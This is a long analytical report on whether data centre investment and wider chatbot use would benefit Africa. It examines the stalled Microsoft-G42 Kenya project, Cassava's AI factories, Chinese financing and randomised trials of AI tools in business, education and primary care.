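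González Laya said European governments, development banks, foundations and companies were already working to bring electricity to hundreds of millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa, and asked, "Where is the US in all of this?" Of the four replies, hers is the most relevant to how many Africans use AI, because a household without electricity gains little from a data centre in the capital.

### Does using AI require a local data centre?

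Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter needs only a connection to a data centre somewhere. The answer takes a few seconds to generate, and sending it from Europe to Nairobi adds a fraction of a second.

Africans already use AI that runs on computers outside the continent. Masiyiwa said that when Cassava approached the chipmaker Nvidia, "they told us there were only 80 Nvidia GPUs" available on the continent, ITWeb reported. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models. Microsoft's estimates imply that roughly 80 million working-age Africans were using generative AI at the end of 2025. Even a hundred times as many GPUs could have handled only a small fraction of that use.

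Kenya topped GWI's ranking for ChatGPT use, although Microsoft had not opened a cloud region there. The United States, by contrast, leads the world in AI infrastructure but not in AI use.

A local data centre matters more to organisations than to individuals. A ministry, for example, may be unwilling or legally unable to store health or tax records abroad. Another reason, given in the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*, is that better data and the ability to build AI tools for local needs may shape the continent's growth. The South African think tank counts 39 African countries with at least one data centre.

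Local computing is also expensive. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa against a global average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Sarah Rees, whose company tracks these prices, blamed scarce supply and costly energy. A start-up in Lagos that can use a distant server can save nearly half, so for now it needs a reason other than cost to stay local. More data centres might bring the African price down.

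So Smith's plan would help governments and software companies more than it would raise the adoption figure he quoted. It could still raise that figure indirectly, if better public services gave people a reason to go online or if a data centre's demand for power led to new power stations that also supplied homes. Those stations could supply villages only if someone also paid for the power lines to reach them.

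### What happened to the data centre in Kenya

Smith's example at Davos was awkward because Microsoft's plan for a data centre in Kenya had stalled. President William Ruto announced the plan on a visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, would invest $1 billion in a site at Olkaria, north-west of Nairobi, where power stations run on underground heat. The data centre would run Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for customers across East Africa.

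Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Kenya's technology ministry sent the Treasury a proposal to release funding for the project, which the Treasury didn't approve. By August 2025 both sides knew that the data centre would miss its opening date of May 2026. In September, four months before Smith spoke at Davos, Semafor reported that nobody had broken ground.

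Ruto blamed a shortage of power. He said in spring 2026 that to switch the data centre on, "we would need to shut off power for half the country." He was assuming the centre would need 1,000 megawatts, in a country that has about 3,000.

His figure is for a much later stage of the project. allAfrica reports that Sandy Okoth, an official at the government agency Invest Kenya, said the plan was to start with 100 megawatts and grow to 1,000. Kenya's demand peaks at about 2,400 megawatts, so the first stage would have added about 4% to the peak and the full version about 40%.

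The $1 billion was for the first phase, according to PC Gamer, and could hardly have paid for 1,000 megawatts. The telecom company Airtel is building a 44-megawatt data centre near Nairobi for $150 million. At that price per megawatt, $1 billion would buy less than 300. Power would have become a serious problem as the site grew, but that doesn't explain why Microsoft and G42 never started.

A dispute over payment better explains why the project faltered. Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity each year, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). The government couldn't promise as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down. Okoth also said the main obstacle was how to allocate risk. He said the guarantees G42 sought for the full expansion would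 have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment."

Ruto had political reasons to emphasise electricity instead. He faces an election in 2027 and was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other projects, which he wants to fund by selling state assets and attracting private investors. The programme would raise Kenya's generating capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030.

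According to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, Microsoft wanted a guarantee from Kenya's government because Kenyan businesses alone wouldn't buy enough computing to justify a $1 billion data centre, and lenders increasingly want assured revenue from projects in riskier countries. The Next Web calls such a request unusual for a large cloud company.

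This supports part of Smith's argument, since investment didn't come without enough demand. In April 2026, Microsoft announced $329 million for South Africa, where private companies already buy a good deal of cloud computing. But what Smith called "free market investment" required a promise of public money before the demand existed.

The Kenyan talks didn't really test whether countries could pool their demand. The Next Web lists Rwanda, Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia among the countries the project would have served, but the guarantee under discussion was Kenya's, so one government would have carried the risk for a regional service. In a fairer version, each country would have committed to its own share, which would have meant negotiating with five governments.

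Even all of the region's existing demand might have been too small to fill the first stage at Olkaria. East Africa's working data centres have a total load of 30 megawatts, according to a 2025 industry report cited by allAfrica, and the first stage would have been more than three times that size. That figure excludes computing that East Africans buy from data centres abroad. Some of that computing might have moved to Kenya, but governments would still have had to create a great deal of new demand.

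Neither side has formally cancelled the project. PC Gamer reported that John Tanui, a senior official at Kenya's information ministry, said it was "not failed or withdrawn" and that its scale "still requires some structuring". Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might build something smaller. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) still described the project as suspended. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

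In October Microsoft announced that it would close part of the engineering centre it opened in Nairobi in 2019. The company told Capital FM that it "remains committed to Kenya", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The engineering centre is separate from the data centre, so its partial closure is weak evidence about the data centre's prospects.

Other companies are going ahead on a smaller scale. Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City* reports that Airtel has been building its data centre since September 2025 and expects to finish in July 2027, a few months late. Oracle, an American rival of Microsoft, plans to put a cloud region inside a data centre owned by iXAfrica, a Nairobi company. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* describes it as moving closer to launch in November 2026. Because Oracle is renting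 space, it doesn't need to fill a whole new data centre.

Kenya's government has also tried to attract investors without guaranteeing their income. It has introduced cheaper off-peak electricity and rules that let companies buy power directly from private producers over the state's lines. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer quoted by allAfrica, suggests going further and putting small modular data centres next to power stations to avoid a ten-year wait for a better grid. His warning about large data centres applies even more to Kenya's neighbours, since a 100-megawatt one would take about a quarter of Rwanda's generating capacity.

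### Microsoft's pledge for the Global South

A month after Davos, Microsoft said it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion in bringing AI to the Global South by the end of the decade. In its previous financial year, it had spent more than $8 billion on data centres serving the Global South. It had also put more than $2 billion that year into technology and training for schools and nonprofits, including donations and discounts as well as cash.

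Five years at that rate would come to about $50 billion, so the pledge may require little more than Microsoft's current rate of spending.

Microsoft doesn't say how much of the $50 billion it says it is on pace to invest will go to Africa. The money is also for India, Mexico, South America, South-East Asia and the Middle East, and the company had already announced $17.5 billion for India, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Microsoft says it is on pace to invest $50 billion* (2026). The $329 million for South Africa is less than 1% of the $50 billion. Smith said the $329 million would pay for land, more capacity in existing data centres, and better supplies of power and water.

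Microsoft's work on internet access may matter more for adoption. The company says it and partners such as Cassava have extended access to 117 million people in Africa, more than its goal of 100 million. That is far more people than use AI on the continent. But extending a network to a community doesn't mean everyone there can afford to use it.

### Cassava's AI factories

Unlike Microsoft in Kenya, Cassava bought equipment before it had enough customers. "If we don't take the first step", its chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa, told Bloomberg, "we can't expect others to go first." TechCentral (2025) reported that Cassava was considering spending up to $720 million on data centres built for AI, which Nvidia calls "AI factories", in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco.

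Cassava planned to install 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by June 2025 and 12,000 across the continent within three to four years. Each GPU cost between $45,000 and $60,000. At $60,000 each, 12,000 GPUs would cost the full $720 million, which seems to leave nothing for buildings or power.

It is unclear how many GPUs Cassava has installed. In late 2025 Masiyiwa said that the 12,000 GPUs were "already here" in Cape Town and that Cassava was distributing them across five sites. In May 2026 Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava's South African business, told ITWeb that the Cape Town site would go live soon. He described 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across the continent as an "aspiration". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the later one suggests that most of the chips were still to come.

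By November 2026 the Cape Town site was running at full capacity, and Cassava was trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for more Nvidia chips. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources for both claims. The possible investors are in the United States and the Middle East, and the talks could still fail.

This is some evidence for Masiyiwa's view that capital is what's missing, since Cassava found customers once it had the chips. But South Africa is the continent's easiest large market for such a business. Cassava can also sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud customers worldwide, as TechCentral notes, so a data centre in Cape Town could fill up without much African demand. Suleman said that expansion to other countries would depend on demand as well as investment.

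### Has the capital come from China?

Chinese money reached Kenya's data centres well before Microsoft did. In 2019 President Uhuru Kenyatta secured $173 million in Chinese financing for a project that includes a national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city. South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* cites research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, on Huawei's deals with governments. Where CSIS could identify the lender, it was almost always Chinese, and usually one of two state banks.

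Kenya hired Huawei for key parts of Konza and for its government cloud. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Geoeconomics & Resource Competition* gives the financing as a key reason. It also helped that Kenya's largest mobile operator, Safaricom, already used Huawei's equipment. Senegal's government borrowed the $18.2 million cost of its national data centre at Diamniadio from the Export-Import Bank of China, Georgetown University reports.

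African taxpayers have to repay these loans whether or not anyone uses the data centre. Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to promise yearly purchases, which would also have left taxpayers paying for capacity they might not need. The main difference is that a loan buys the government its own data centre, while a purchase commitment gives it the use of somebody else's. In both cases Africans would ultimately pay much of the bill, and the foreign partner would mainly decide when they pay it.

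Akwagyiram (2026), in *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa*, argues that non-Chinese investors are at a disadvantage because they "must grapple with balance sheets and ballot papers". A Chinese state bank has a mandate to promote Chinese industry abroad, so it can accept a lower return than Microsoft, which answers to shareholders.

Smith's forecast still looks too simple. After the Olkaria talks broke down, the companies expanding in Kenya were Airtel and Oracle, neither of which is Chinese. MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, has set up a data centre venture with an investor from the United Arab Emirates, and Popa suggests that Gulf investors may want to spread their risk after attacks on data centres at home. In Egypt, Cassava is working with Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric on a $1 billion project.

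Egypt is also where American and Chinese companies are competing most directly. Huawei has bid to supply 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips for Egyptian data centres. The US State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

That partly answers González Laya's question about the US. *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town* (Schutters, 2026) reports that the US government's development bank announced a large investment in Africa's digital networks on the eve of a technology festival in Cape Town in November 2026. The Trump administration also says it has helped to close 37 commercial deals in Africa, worth $25.67 billion in total, according to the Fox News article *US beats China on Africa data centers and AI infrastructure deals* (2026). That total isn't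 limited to digital projects.

About a quarter of that total is a single $6.2 billion contract for a data centre and hydropower plant in Lesotho. This is more than twice Lesotho's annual economic output, so counting it as investment before construction would be premature. The plan is a good example of what Smith hoped for, since it combines a data centre with a new supply of power.

Promises are much easier to trace than spending, as the table shows.

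| Project | Sum announced | Known spending | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | $1 billion | No construction | Stalled, not formally cancelled |
| Microsoft, South Africa | $329 million | Not reported | Expansion announced in April 2026 |
| Microsoft, Global South | $50 billion by 2030 | Over $10 billion in one financial year | Continuing, African share not given |
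| Cassava, five countries | Up to $720 million | Not reported | Cape Town full, up to $1 billion more sought |
| Cassava and partners, Egypt | $1 billion | Not reported | In development |
| Airtel, Kenya | $150 million | Not reported | Under construction, due July 2027 |
| Huawei, Konza, Kenya | $173 million | Not reported | Financing secured in 2019, Huawei hired |
| Huawei, Diamniadio, Senegal | $18.2 million | Not reported | Built with a Chinese loan |
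| Huawei, Egypt | Not reported | None reported | Bid made, US preparing a rival offer |
| Convalt Energy, Lesotho | $6.2 billion | Not reported | Contract won |

### DeepSeek and the cheap models already in use

China may gain more users in Africa through software than by building data centres. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It attributes this to the chatbot being free and to Chinese companies' partnerships with telecom firms. It also notes that DeepSeek does well where American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology.

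The estimate compares Africa with other regions, so it doesn't mean that most Africans who use AI use DeepSeek. If 3% of AI users elsewhere used DeepSeek, for example, the African share would be between 6% and 12%. Microsoft puts DeepSeek's share in China at 89%. Microsoft could also be missing much of the use that the telecom partnerships created, since most of it would be on phones.

DeepSeek also publishes its model under a licence that lets anyone run and adapt it, so an African company can run it on its own computers without sending data to China. Microsoft describes open-source AI as a possible "geopolitical instrument" that extends Chinese influence. That may be true of the free chatbot and its promotion, but it is less obviously true of a copy that a Kenyan hospital runs for itself.

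American companies can also offer open models, which is one answer to Sunak's question. In October 2026 Cassava began offering Nvidia's open Nemotron models from its own data centres. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* presents this as a way for businesses to use such models without building their own infrastructure. But the service is for companies and doesn't compete with a free chatbot for ordinary users.

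### Microsoft's interest and digital sovereignty

Microsoft sells what Smith advises African governments to buy. Azure is one of the few cloud platforms big enough to host ministries' services, and moving to another supplier later is expensive. The guarantee Microsoft sought in Kenya would have turned Smith's general advice into a contract with Microsoft. His warning about China also helps the company because it encourages Western governments and development banks to support American suppliers.

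This doesn't make the economics wrong, because investors would respond to government demand whether the government bought from Oracle or from an African company. But the advice leaves out how much control the government would keep, which a buyer should ask about.

African critics object that foreign data centres can take away digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and the systems that hold it. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) compares the data centre planned near Naivasha with the flower farms already there, which grow roses for export. It argues that technology companies come for land, cheap resources and weak regulation, and often disregard local rights. This argument resembles Smith's own story about colonial railways, with Microsoft in the role of the railway company.

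The Nigerian technology site TechCabal applies the objection to both the United States and China. It describes the American projects as plugging Africa into "American-dominated cloud ecosystems", and it takes seriously the warning that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state. American law gives the authorities similar, if more limited, powers over data that American cloud companies hold abroad. A government that moves its records from a server in Ireland to an American company's server in Nairobi therefore does little to change who can be ordered to hand them over.

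Microsoft replies that customers can have both foreign investment and control. It offers cloud services with extra controls for governments, private versions that a country can keep separate, and partnerships with national companies. It promises that customers will keep their AI-based innovations and intellectual property. It also argues that Africa and the rest of the Global South need so much money for data centres, connectivity and electricity that it is "difficult to imagine" raising it without foreign investment.

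The point about money is hard to dispute. Even Cassava, which promotes its AI factories as a way to keep intelligence "securely within borders", buys its chips from Nvidia and is looking for investors abroad. The promises about control are harder to judge in general because they depend on the terms of each contract, such as who holds the encryption keys and whether a government can move its data out without a heavy penalty.

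African ownership doesn't settle every local complaint either. Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* reports that some data centres in South Africa added diesel for backup power until they exceeded the limits for environmental approval, and only then applied for permission. One site it examines, in Cape Town, belongs to Africa Data Centres, a Cassava company.

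Some governments want to keep their data in the country, whoever owns the data centre. In 2021 Senegal followed China's model, which requires servers to be inside the country. Kenya now has its first "sovereign cloud", and Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* presents it as the end of having to send sensitive data thousands of kilometres away. This is a problem for Smith's plan, because a shared data centre in Kenya would be as foreign to Ugandans or Tanzanians as one in Europe. If their governments adopted Senegal's rule, the project would lose the public customers it needs most.

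## Does wider use bring benefits, and what safeguards does it need?

Raising AI use in Africa is worth the money only if people and countries gain from it. At Davos, Smith largely assumed they would and offered no evidence that a country with few users would end up poorer.

That premise combines three claims: that people work or learn better with AI, that these gains add up to a higher national income, and, boldest of all, that countries that adopt AI late fall behind permanently. Researchers have tested the claim about individuals in several African trials, with mixed results. The claims about countries rest mostly on projections and on the history of earlier technologies.

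### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They randomly chose who would get an AI business assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave advice through WhatsApp. They then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 2.5%, which could easily go undetected in a trial with 640 businesses.

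Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgment to filter them out. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably give better advice, but owners would still have to choose among its suggestions.

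Summaries of this trial tend to overstate its results. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* says at one point that the assistant improved business performance, but not for less profitable firms. The trial found an average effect of roughly zero and a loss for the weaker half of firms.

### Tutors in Nigeria and Ghana

World Bank researchers tested AI tutoring in Edo State, southern Nigeria, in mid-2024. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, used random assignment to evaluate a six-week after-school programme in which students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot. Vota (2025), in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*, puts the number of students at 800, all in their first year of senior secondary school.

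Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, according to the abstract of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. But the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students would almost certainly pick up by using a chatbot for six weeks. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations, which would move the same student to about the 59th percentile.

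This is still a large effect for six weeks. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay equated it to 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. If that conversion is based on the 0.31 figure, students gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in an ordinary year, so the comparison partly reflects how little they normally learn. The trial also tested the programme as a whole, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of English after school rather than from the chatbot.

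In a longer trial in Ghana, students had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message. The World Bank reports that they gained roughly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per student.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officers must read a red warning before continuing.

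*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. For diagnosis, that meant one fewer visit with an error in every 18. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians judged visits from the written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

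A later trial was better designed to test whether patients benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

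Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After that, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have prevented a few failures per thousand patients, or none. The researchers estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

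Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The AI cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, but the trial found no improvement in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Fourteen days may be too short for the trial to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent the child home, the trial might not have recorded a treatment failure within two weeks. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the tool helps.

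The tool can also make care worse. Penda's own audit of an earlier version found nothing unsafe in 100 randomly selected cases. Physicians then reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) and found potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the physicians probably applied a stricter standard.

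Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of those 115 cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Safety problems were already present in 547 of the original notes, and the AI tool helped to reduce them in only 118.

In the later trial, the experts rated 92% of a sample of red-alert advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. These clinicians would all count as AI users, regardless of whether the advice was good or whether they followed it.

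### From better work to a richer country

None of these trials can show that AI raises national income, because each compared people within one country over weeks or months. If a Nairobi shopkeeper sells more because of better marketing, some of the customers may come from the shop next door. A student's better English adds to the economy only years later, and only if there is a job that uses it. Recovering sooner makes a patient better off but adds very little to national income.

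Economists usually estimate the national effect by combining the gain on each task with the share of the economy those tasks make up. A simple version is:

national gain = share of work AI can help with × share of that work where people use it × saving on each task

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can help with 40% of the work in a rich country, people use it for a quarter of that work, and it cuts the cost of the work it's used for by 20%. The overall gain is 2%. In a poorer country where most people farm or trade, AI might help with 15% of the work and people might use it for a tenth of that. With the same 20% saving, the gain would be 0.3%. If people there also used AI for a quarter of the work it can help with, the gain would rise to 0.75%, still well under half the rich country's.

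The World Bank finds a similar pattern with real data. It expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing ones and attributes about two-thirds of the gap to wider adoption. This is the best support for Smith's premise, but the calculation assumes that more use raises productivity, so it can't test that assumption.

Its estimates also vary widely. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises average potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. In the least optimistic, advanced economies reach only 1.3%. Most of the decade is already over, so the top figure is hard to believe as a ten-year average. According to the report, firm evidence of faster growth is hard to find.

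Low use has protected some jobs so far. The Bank reports that after ChatGPT's launch, advertisements for the jobs AI can most easily replace fell clearly in rich countries but hardly at all in poorer ones. But an African country can lose work because of AI use elsewhere. If a company in London replaces a call centre in Cairo with software, Egypt loses those jobs whether 5% or 50% of Egyptians use chatbots. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, although other studies find that AI increases outsourcing or has no effect on it.

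### Do late adopters lose for good?

The argument that late adoption does lasting harm is based on earlier technologies. The World Bank says that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, and that countries without the necessary infrastructure, skills and institutions benefited least. But those countries also lacked much else, so the history doesn't show how much they lost by adopting late.

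Firms that adopt AI early could gain an advantage because firms build on what they already have. In the Bank's surveys in six developing countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, better-managed and more innovative firms were more likely to adopt it. If AI takes over the office work for foreign clients that helped India and the Philippines grow, African countries that hoped to follow them may be unable to.

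On the other hand, a country that starts late gets a better tool for less money. According to the World Bank, the price of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents two years later. Sunak made the related point on the panel that a country can benefit most from a technology without having invented it.

A delay in using chatbots therefore looks much less serious than a delay in building the power lines and good schools that make them useful. People can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while power lines and good schools take decades. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Such poor literacy is more likely to leave a country permanently behind than a few years of low AI use.

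### The World Bank's case for small AI

In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for a World Bank report, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says poor countries should adapt small, low-cost AI tools to local conditions and don't need "large models or big data centers". Smith's plan differs in seeking to attract data centres, but both would start with electricity, connectivity and skills.

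The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes "small AI" as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Nuru, for example, is a phone app that identifies crop disease from a photograph of a leaf. It works offline, and in one study it was more accurate than agricultural advisers. Parameters are the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. A model with up to ten billion of them can run on a phone or laptop, while one with more than a hundred billion needs a data centre and a constant connection.

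But the World Bank also applies the term to large models that people reach from a basic phone. Examples include Rori and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary call. These tools need a big data centre, but it doesn't have to be in the user's country. The Nigerian and Nairobi trials also used large OpenAI models. Much of the African evidence on generative AI therefore supports cheap access to large models at least as much as it supports small models.

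PROMPTS, a text service for new and expectant mothers in Kenya, comes closer to the Bank's idea because it uses an open model adapted to Swahili. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access learned more and sought care more often. But the charity behind it announced that model only in August 2024, six months before the trial's results appeared, so the women may well have used an earlier version.

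The Bank acknowledges several drawbacks. Smaller models can do less and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' images because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. Companies may also see no profit in serving people who can't pay, so governments or donors would have to fund many of these tools. Few studies check whether the tools work. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

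### Would a count of chatbot users show these benefits?

Microsoft's index would miss most people who use these tools, because it starts from visits to a list of AI services on Windows computers.

| Tool | How people reach it | Would the index record its users? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot tutor, Nigeria | Chatbot | Yes, on Windows computers that share data |
| Business adviser, Kenya | WhatsApp | No |
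| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinic's medical records software | Probably not |
| Rori, Ghana | Text message | No |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Text message | No |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Voice call | No |
| Nuru | Phone app, offline | No |

Many of them may also use ChatGPT, and the index could count them for that. But a successful tutoring service could reach a million children by text message without changing their country's figure. Even a perfect count of generative AI users wouldn't include people for using Nuru, since it classifies pictures and doesn't generate anything.

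Counting users also misses people who benefit from someone else's use. Penda's clinics have just over 100 clinical officers and record more than 1,000 visits a day, so even a perfect count would add about 100 users and leave out the patients. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and the people in those cases don't need to use a computer.

So a country below 10% could benefit more from AI than one above it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* warns that without reliable infrastructure, skills and good management, access will spread faster than "meaningful adoption".

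### Trust and regulation

The other panelists were more cautious about wider use. Masiyiwa had warned against treating AI as a "magic bullet", and in a clip from GZERO Media (2026) he said it needed "a lot more leadership than we are providing". He feared that governments would act only after something had gone badly wrong, which he called a "Three Mile Island moment" after the American nuclear accident of 1979. He also noted that Africa has little influence over how the world manages AI.

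González Laya wanted efficiency to be "married with trust", according to GZERO Media, and in a separate interview she called for clear regulation to maintain that trust. But the African trials suggest that more trust isn't always better. Kenya's struggling shopkeepers trusted their assistant too much, and Penda's clinicians often ignored good advice. People need a way to tell when to rely on AI, and a law can help by requiring tests but can't provide that by itself.

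Bremmer worried about what AI does to societies, especially if it becomes "a trusted friend" that shapes politics at scale. That danger grows with adoption, because a chatbot that nudges its users' opinions matters far more where most people use it than where one person in twenty does. None of the trials tested for such an effect.

Peggy Hicks of the UN Human Rights Office then asked about safeguards, and the panel discussed how to protect children, privacy and trust before a backlash slows progress. Smith replied that people may not need regulation to do good, but they need it "to fundamentally protect against the darkest side of human nature."

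That is a real concession from the president of a company that regulators would oversee, but it covers only fraud, abuse and other deliberate harm. Rules aimed only at bad actors would not have caught the harms in the Kenyan studies, which were unintended. A business assistant gave struggling owners advice they couldn't use, and a clinical tool sometimes recommended the wrong drug.

Sunak argued against legislating too early, which could freeze innovation. He wanted governments to build the capacity to understand the risks, and to "be a little bit humble" and adapt as they go. The World Bank similarly recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and using existing laws where those standards fall short.

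Penda's experience offers some support for this approach. Nobody could have written a good rule for AI Consult before physicians had reviewed what it told clinicians, and the company's own audit had missed the problem. But Kenya had health authorities and an ethics committee that could approve the study, and researchers who could run an independent trial. Many African countries have much less of this capacity. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. Waiting to see what goes wrong is riskier where nobody is checking than it would be in Britain.
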